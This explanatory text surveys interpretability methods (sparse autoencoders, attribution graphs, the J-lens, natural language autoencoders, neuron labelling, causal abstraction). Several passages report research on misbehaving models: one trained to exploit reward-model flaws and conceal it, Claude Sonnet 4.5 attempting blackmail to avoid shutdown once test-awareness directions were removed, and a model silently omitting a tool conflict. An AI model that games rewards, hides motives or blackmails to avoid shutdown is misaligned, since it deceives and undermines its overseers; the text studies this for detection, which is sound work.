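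The triangle shows a strength and a weakness of this method. A sparse autoencoder with three features, trained on many vectors from our plane, should find directions close to A, B and C, because these rebuild each common input with one active feature, which no pair of axes can do. But suppose French texts about baseball are common in the training data. They produce the vector (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder with a fourth feature could learn this direction and rebuild the vector with one feature at strength 1, where A and B together would need a total strength of 2. "French baseball" would then appear as a feature, although we built the example with only three.

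Researchers see a related effect in practice, called feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on some inputs where it should because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. In our example, the French feature would not activate on French texts about baseball. The label "French text" would fit most of the passages that activate the feature, but someone relying on that label would wrongly conclude that the baseball texts are not in French.

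The autoencoder does not label the features it learns, so each is initially just a numbered column of D. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Researchers can also check which words the direction makes the model more likely to produce. Websites such as Neuronpedia store these descriptions for thousands of features in open models. The measurements researchers use during training, such as reconstruction error, cannot replace this step because, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes, they do not test whether features match meaningful concepts.

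### Following features from input to output

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how one set of features leads to the next. To study that, researchers use transcoders, which have the same two parts but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore reads one direction in the input and writes another in the output, and researchers can use the transcoder in place of the block's thousands of neurons.

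An attribution graph connects such features for one prompt. The method holds the attention proportions at the values they had on that prompt, which makes the influence of one feature on another much easier to calculate. If a feature has strength 2, and each unit of it raises the input to a later feature by 0.3, the connection between them has a value of 0.6. Researchers follow the strongest connections backwards from the model's output word and discard the weak ones until the diagram is small enough to read.

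In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the second line began, rather than only when the model reached its end. It also showed connections from these features to the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

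In a more recent example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The right answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, which suggests that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Both this feature and one for "ends in 92" influenced the reply, but the feature for 91 had more influence.

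Each of these graphs explains one response to one prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses superposition as a central obstacle to making a general map of which features affect which others. In our triangle, a neuron in the next layer that reads the French direction also receives −0.5 whenever the text is about baseball, so the weights contain a connection from baseball to that neuron that serves no purpose. Most such connections do not matter on a single prompt, because most features are inactive, but a map of the whole model would have to separate them from the useful ones.

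### The standing of sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Researchers still use and develop sparse autoencoders, though with lower expectations than in 2024. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation, and called the method a valuable tool. Other groups have reported disappointing results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a July comparison of ways to detect odd behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into models, left sparse autoencoders out of its main results, explaining that on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, the features produced so much noise that little usable signal remained. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), learned features can themselves be polysemantic, and several can duplicate one another.

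Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help uncover what a language model was concealing. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The tested model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher when they include chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated investigator had to find out what explained the model's odd habits. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model, which was what connected the habits. The autoencoder's training data contained no documents about the supposed flaws, and earlier work had found that autoencoders trained with such documents did help. A sparse autoencoder may therefore miss a concept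 because it was rare in the autoencoder's own training data, even when the concept is central to the model's behavior.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a similar change of mind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a later project on models that detect when someone is testing them, the method that worked used a single pair of prompts and subtracted the activations on one from those on the other. This result counts against trying to list all of a model's features automatically, but it supports the idea that concepts are directions, because the difference between two activation vectors is itself a direction.

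### Reading activations as lists of words

The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, avoids the labelling step by starting with words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. (Strictly speaking, it does this for tokens.)

The method relies on the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry records how much one coordinate of the final residual stream would rise if one coordinate at the chosen layer rose slightly. The researchers calculate this table for the current position and all later ones, then average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's final matrix to get a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the readout.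 An older method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to h, as if the chosen layer were the last one. It gives similar results near the end of the network but much worse ones in earlier layers.

The averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose a direction stands for "spider". It may strongly raise the score of "eight" in a prompt about how many legs an animal has, and it may raise the score of "phobia" in a prompt about fears. Over a thousand varied prompts, these effects mostly average out, and the tendency to produce the word "spider" remains.

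The researchers then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout at intermediate layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts. If these were 4 and 0.5, for example, they would subtract 3.5 times the "spider" direction, add 3.5 times the "ant" direction, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

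On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step of this kind, the exchange produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals began to work considerably earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers. If the animal exchange worked only because the "ant" direction contains a little of the direction for "6", we would expect both exchanges to begin working at the same depth.

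A further experiment tested whether different parts of the model use the same direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which the direction for "France" was replaced with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model then answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This was one of the better cases. Across all 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and number words, the replacement succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original word's direction was already weak, and number words had the worst results. The model may store small numbers in a different form from the directions for their words.

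The lens covers only a small part of what is in the activations. When the researchers approximated each activation vector by combining a few word directions, usually no more than 25, the combination never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, the total amount by which activations differ between inputs. This small part still matters in tasks with hidden steps. On 90 prompts, the researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part that word directions could account for and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the word directions at their original values.

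Other tasks hardly depend on the word directions. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also store the language in some form that the swap did not change. This complicates the picture in which each concept has one direction. "Spanish" would be an accurate label for the direction that the researchers changed, but it would wrongly suggest that the model relies on that direction when writing Spanish.

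*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes other limits of the lens. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It lists words without their relations, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which belongs to which. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense to human readers.

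Outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment noted that the lens identifies variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. They also had reservations about an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which the researchers took as evidence that its suspicion of a test had been holding it back. However, removing these directions also reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test, from 71% to 3%. Some of the change in behaviour may come from the missing sentences, since the model's earlier text is part of its input. The exchanges that change a single next word, such as 8 to 6, do not have this problem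 and are better evidence.

### Translating activations into prose

Natural language autoencoders go further and describe an activation in several short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average of

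|h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions and becomes more likely to write those that lead to a good reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries by another Claude model, which is given the text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at that point. Without this initial training, some runs ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variance.

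The descriptions have proved useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the test with the secretive model, investigators using a natural language autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% with other tools. The comparison with sparse autoencoders somewhat favours the natural language autoencoder, because its verbaliser started as a copy of the secretive model and so already had the relevant knowledge in its weights. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model replied, they repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

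The descriptions also contain many false statements. One wrongly stated that a text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system, claims about the general theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for statements about what the model is computing, which interest them most.

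False descriptions can still produce good reconstructions, so a good reconstruction score does not show that a description is true, and training for that score may not remove false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which one system was trained in the normal way and another on practice descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the normal system accounted for 70% of the variance and the other for 68%, although only 0.7% of the second system's claims were plausible. Even in the normal system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that both systems usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the vector. The model and dataset were small, and Anthropic's larger system does much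 better on plausibility, though its reconstruction score is lower, at 61%.

Natural language autoencoders do not depend on concepts being directions. The verbaliser is a full language model and may pick up information that the activations store in a more complicated way, so its successes are only weak support for the view. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on the couplet about the carrot. They took the description of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors, which is a direction, to the model's residual stream at that one position. About half the time, the model wrote a second line with the new rhyme, such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".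 Other attempts were less coherent, and one ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

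## The view that single neurons carry meaning

Researchers looked for meaning in single neurons long before they looked for it in directions. Neurons are already part of the network, so nobody has to train a second network to find them, and the weights record exactly how they connect to each other. According to *Curve Detectors*, a study of one family of neurons in image models, researchers might be able to reverse engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between them formed meaningful circuits. The view that single neurons carry meaning lost most of its supporters between 2020 and 2023. It returned in late 2026, and its best-known advocate had earlier helped write the paper that did much to discredit it.

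### Scoring neurons against labelled pictures

In most image networks, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of activations, one for each position. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used these grids to label neurons automatically. They merged several image datasets into one, called Broden, whose labels cover more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of these, the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

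The method runs the network on every image and finds the level of activation that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image and marks the regions above that level. It then compares these regions with the labelled pixels for every concept in turn, using the score

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose that lamps cover 10,000 pixels in the whole collection, a neuron's strongest regions cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both areas. Together the areas cover 36,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000/36,000, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, so they would label this neuron "lamp", even though 87% of the area where it is most active contains no lamp. Changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network, but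 not which networks have more of them. If a neuron scores above the cutoff for several concepts, the analysis keeps only the concept with the highest score, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be labeled only as a cat detector.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that most activated each neuron. They checked only neurons that people had already been able to label by hand. In the last of the five layers tested, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the handwritten ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the handwritten ones. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to, and a neuron cannot score well on a concept that is missing from the collection. For example, the method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal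 lines". Both labels fit the pictures that activate the neuron most, but only "horizontal lines" predicts that the neuron would also respond to a window blind.

### Curves, cats and cars

Feature visualisation creates an image that activates a chosen neuron, without needing a list of concepts. It uses the same slopes as training, but to change the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. The program starts with random noise, works out how to change each pixel to make the neuron more active, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats this many times. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

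*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) combined this method with several others to study InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its most thorough case is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. Feature visualisation produces curves for these neurons, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected angle. Drawings of curves also activate them, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell and that of the next in the family rose. The weights fit this pattern too, since each neuron gets positive input from earlier curve detectors at a similar angle and negative input from those at the opposite angle. Later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement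 circuit by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

Few labels in this field have as much evidence as "curve detector", but Olah and colleagues still allowed that such a neuron might have some rare second use. They thought most neurons could be understood this way, but they also described two exceptions, which became better known than the curve detectors.

Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to "some subtle shared feature". Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

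The other exception was a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the researchers found no neuron just for cars, and the car signal went to several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. The researchers concluded that the network saved neurons by representing cars across neurons that also had another function, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition.

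Single neurons seemed harder to interpret in language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations on them and wrote a description of the neuron. It then tried to predict the activations from the description alone, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real values. Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer language model. A rater scored its neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not "a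 natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### The same neurons, six years later

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew both exceptions. The revival had already begun. In January, for example, Arora and colleagues had shown that neurons could explain a model's behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features could. But Cammarata's essay challenged the original reasons for giving up on neurons.

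*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay (高, 2026), describes the new reading of 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapered fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. On this account, the whiskers and fur in the old visualisations came from the method. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, and a program that can change pixels freely can raise the activation by adding animal features. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most.

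The fireboat is the strongest part of this evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not expect it to respond to a jet of water. The round objects are less informative than they seem, because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the next layer receives a zero for a round object just as it does for a picture with no particular shape. The most direct test would be the one Olah and colleagues used for curves. A plain V drawn on an empty background should activate the neuron strongly, and whiskers without a V should not.

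The supposed dog neurons in the circuit turn out to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. 高 writes that the old visualisations showed dogs because the training images contain far more dogs than cars. Software agents traced the car signal and switched off parts of the network to see what changed. They found that the signal goes through the "facing the camera" neurons to later neurons for both cars and dogs. If "car" were stored in a particular combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to decode that combination, and Cammarata writes that none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

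This takes away the example that gave superposition its name. Superposition can still happen, since the small networks of Elhage and colleagues learned it without help. To find out what an image network does when it has too few neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were readable and responded to a wider range of features. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

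That experiment is a weaker test than it looks. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were rare, and almost every photograph contains curves. The superposition hypothesis does not predict that a network will combine unrelated features in one neuron when those features are always present.

A better test is the last layer, where neurons respond to particular kinds of object, most of which are absent from most pictures. Almost none of the original network's neurons in this layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in this layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has different neurons for different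 kinds. When there were too few neurons to represent rare features separately, related features shared a neuron, rather than unrelated ones. Retraining with the original architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret, so how easily a network's neurons can be interpreted depends partly on its design.

### Neurons that branch out

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. In one language model, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

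If superposition is right, and a network packs features together merely because they rarely occur at the same time, it could have packed them in many other ways, so we learn little from which ones share a neuron. If recursive generalization is right, and neurons branch out from one feature to the next, the features that share a neuron should be neighbours, and copies of the network saved during training should show the neuron reaching them one after another. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable neurons, and reports that they did expand to neighbouring features.

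A chain of small steps can lead anywhere. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other things that are yellow, round or found in such fields. Each step is reasonable, but the label "rapeseed flowers" would not lead anyone to expect broccoli. A person who knows the neuron's history can explain why it responds to both without having a short label that predicts what it will respond to next. An inventive reader could also find a path between almost any two things, so the saved copies matter because they can show whether the neuron really took that path.

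### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The figure is for neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation taken separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles makes the result look a little better than counting neurons would. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two poles with one function each. Counting this way is reasonable because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, but the 90% figure applies only to poles. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about one neuron in five would have at least one pole outside the 90%.

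The comparison with 1.7% in 2023 is also less direct than it seems, because the new audit uses different models and better tools, and the two studies measure different things. Bills and colleagues scored how well a description predicted activations, while the new audit assesses whether a pole's activations serve a single function.

That judgement depends on the auditor's choices, as Cammarata admits. One choice is how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to texts about the ship, but also responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Another choice is whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Cammarata included an overall figure mainly because early readers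 felt lost without one, and thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many things there are.

Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several of their comments from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible because they measure different things. A person could have a good label for nine poles in ten and still not know how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons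 matter.

### Grouping a neuron's activations by cause and use

If the number of jobs depends on what someone regards as one topic, it might help to stop counting topics. Each time a neuron becomes strongly active, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. This gives a small circuit around the neuron for that occasion. They group occasions with similar circuits and call each group a mode.

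One of their neurons, in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose neurons for place names drive its activation in texts about Denver and in texts about skiing at Aspen, and it affects the same later neurons in both. The grouping would put these texts in one mode, although cities and skiing are different topics. If neurons for severe weather drive its activation in a tornado warning, and it affects different later neurons, the grouping would put that text in a second mode. In principle, someone could compare the circuits by neuron number alone, without first deciding what any neuron means.

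Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that matters far more to the output than the rest. The other neurons had only a few important modes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that the activations a model relies on most serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

The method still needs a cutoff, but in a different place. Two circuits are never identical, so someone has to decide how similar they must be to count as one mode. The choice of texts also matters, because a mode that is rare in ordinary text could be the main one in unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt itself. Such inputs matter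 more for predicting dangerous behaviour than their share of the training data would suggest.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most labels describe the texts that make a neuron active. In a November 2026 study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron then does. A neuron in a transformer can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector, so two unrelated jobs would interfere with each other. If the vector contained both "cat" and "car", the neuron would add some "car" to the residual stream every time the text was about a cat, and the rest of the network would have to cancel it or work despite it.

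Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find which words each neuron's vector promotes. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Counting the unrelated inputs that activate a neuron can give a different result. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention "John", but in both prompts the neuron makes "John" a more likely next word.

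It is less clear whether this neuron has one mode or two in the sense of Tigges and colleagues. It has the same effect on the output in both prompts, but the earlier neurons that drive it presumably differ, since one prompt is about software and the other about scripture. The answer would depend on how heavily the grouping weighs the neuron's causes against its effects.

The 1% figure has two limits. The J-lens lists only single tokens, so it could miss a second contribution of another kind, such as an effect on grammar or text layout. The phrase "at once" also excludes neurons that promote one concept by adding their vector and an unrelated one by subtracting it. Still, the result counts against the view that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. Such mixtures should show up in the output vectors, where a neuron's different contributions can be separated only by sign.

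Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to different layers to test whether a label that is right in one layer is right in another. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If they had not, researchers would have needed a separate set of labels for each layer.

In another experiment, the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the old idea that knowledge is spread out. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, whereas the parts of a distributed code of the kind Hinton described need not mean anything separately. This supports the view that single neurons carry meaning, but it also means that a person who has found one well-labelled neuron has usually not found the cause of the answer. Even if we knew what each neuron meant, we would still have to find out how they combine.

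The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study used the labels to choose neurons for particular tasks, such as detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search program chose them by reading their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words that their vectors promoted. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The labels were the main guide to choosing the neurons, and nobody had adjusted the neurons for these tasks, so the labels must be roughly right about many of them.

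None of this settles the 90% figure, which covers all the neurons in a model, not a selection chosen for some purpose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) plans a labelling study to test it. Including fakes could solve much of the problem of deciding what counts as one main job. The researchers could mix sets of passages that most strongly activate a single neuron with fake sets drawn at random from several neurons' passages, then ask labellers who don't know which are fake whether each set shows one main job. Strict labellers would give low counts for both kinds of set and generous labellers high counts for both, but the gap between real and fake sets would show how much of the order comes from the network and how much from the labeller.

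## The view that a unit means what its causal role makes it mean

Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), to the exclusive-or network and give it an outgoing weight of 0. It is active exactly when the first input is on, so anyone who studied what activates it would label it "first input on" and never find an exception. But the label would not help explain how the network gets its answer, because changing h3 cannot affect y. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network of this kind to argue that probes cannot show what causes a model's output.

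Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues at Stanford University propose a stricter standard. A label fits a unit when changing the unit changes the output in the way that changing the labelled variable would. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when an algorithm that people can understand is a faithful simplification of a network's low-level causes. In their theory, a unit can equally be a neuron, a direction or a group of either, and researchers use experiments to test whether they chose it well.

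### A formula for faithful simplification

A causal model is a list of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. The addition reading of the exclusive-or network is also one, with these rules:

count = x1 + x2

carry = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0

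digit = count − 2 × carry

An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we run the addition model on inputs 1 and 1 but fix the carry at 0, the digit comes out as 2. The rules still determine this result, even though 2 is not a binary digit.

To compare a network L with a simpler model H, we need an alignment map, τ, which translates the network's activations into values of the simpler model's variables. H is a causal abstraction of L if

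τ(L(x, I ← i)) = H(τ(x), τ(I ← i))

for every input x and every intervention I ← i that τ can translate. (I ← i means setting the units I to the values i.) On the left, we do an experiment on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the experiment first and do it on the simpler model. The two must always agree.

The definition comes from Beckers and Halpern (2018), who compare several versions of it in *Abstracting Causal Models*. They call one version, constructive abstraction, "the cleanest and arguably easiest to use". In this version, each variable of the simpler model has its own group of low-level variables. The groups cannot overlap, and τ does not depend on variables outside them. The simpler model can therefore have far fewer variables and connections than the network.

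### Swapping values between inputs

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, and τ may have no translation for activations that no input produces. Researchers therefore rely mostly on interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record a unit's value. They then run it on another input, the base, while holding the unit at that value. They make the same swap in the simpler model and compare its output with the network's.

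The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first adds x and y and stores the sum at a certain location. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If we replace the value at that location with the value it has on the source input (4, 5, 6), the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

One swap is weak evidence, because other hypotheses can predict the same answer. If the location stored y + z, the answer would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and x + z would give 12 too. A source of (2, 7, 9) separates the three hypotheses, since x + y now predicts 12, y + z predicts 17 and x + z predicts 13. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the simpler model give the same output. The simpler model passes if this accuracy is 100% for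 every variable and the swaps cover all pairs of inputs.

### The two readings of the exclusive-or network

We can test the logic and addition readings by running the network on the base input 11 with h2 set to the value it takes on the source input 10. h1 stays at 2, h2 changes from 1 to 0, and y becomes 2. The addition reading predicts this output, because the count is 2 and there is no carry to subtract. The logic reading predicts 1, because "at least one" is true and "both" is now false.

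Swaps can combine the values of h1 and h2 in six ways:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs that produce this | Network's y | Addition predicts | Logic predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 01, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | −2 | −2 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping h2. The addition reading is right for all of them, and the logic reading is right for 10 (62.5%). But all ten are swaps between inputs with the same h2, so they change nothing. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a poor hypothesis would score.

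Which readings pass depends on how we translate activations into values, and the network's weights don't determine that translation. Suppose we count any output above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0, and do the same with the addition reading's predictions. Then 2 becomes 1, −1 and −2 become 0, and both readings pass every swap. This is sensible if y controls a lamp that lights above 0.5 volts. But if y feeds into another layer that multiplies it by a weight, the difference between 1 and 2 matters, and only the addition reading passes.

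Even with the generous translation, the test still rules out some models. People who add by hand work out the carry from the count, so someone might replace the carry's rule with "1 if the count is 2, otherwise 0". This makes no difference on ordinary inputs. But if we take 11 as the base and give the count its value from 10, the new model also changes the carry to 0 and predicts a digit of 1. In the network, h2 does not depend on h1, so it stays at 1 and y is −1, which counts as 0. The new model keeps the labels "count" and "carry". The swap shows that the count does not cause the carry, which no list of what activates each neuron could have shown.

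A defender of the logic reading can object that the two readings disagree only in the last three rows, which no input produces, and that what a network does in states it never enters should not matter. Those who tie meaning to causal role reply that a claim about causes is a claim about what would happen if something changed. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a causal structure as a set of counterfactual statements about interventions. Without the last three rows, the experiment would add nothing to the original table, which both readings fit. But the objection does show that the test gives equal weight to ordinary and artificial states, and someone who wants to predict a network's normal behaviour may not care about the artificial ones.

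Swaps also cannot determine what the inputs and outputs stand for. The experimenter has to decide that before starting, so no swap could show whether h2 means "both switches up" or "neither switch up" after the electrician has rewired the staircase. More generally, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes agreement with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the model to implement it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that researchers can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm if they may choose any alignment map, however complicated.

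### Rotating before the swap

The early experiments looked for each variable in its own group of neurons, which fails if the network spreads a variable across neurons that also carry others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The network checks whether both of its inputs are on:

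h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

y = h1 + h2 − 1.8

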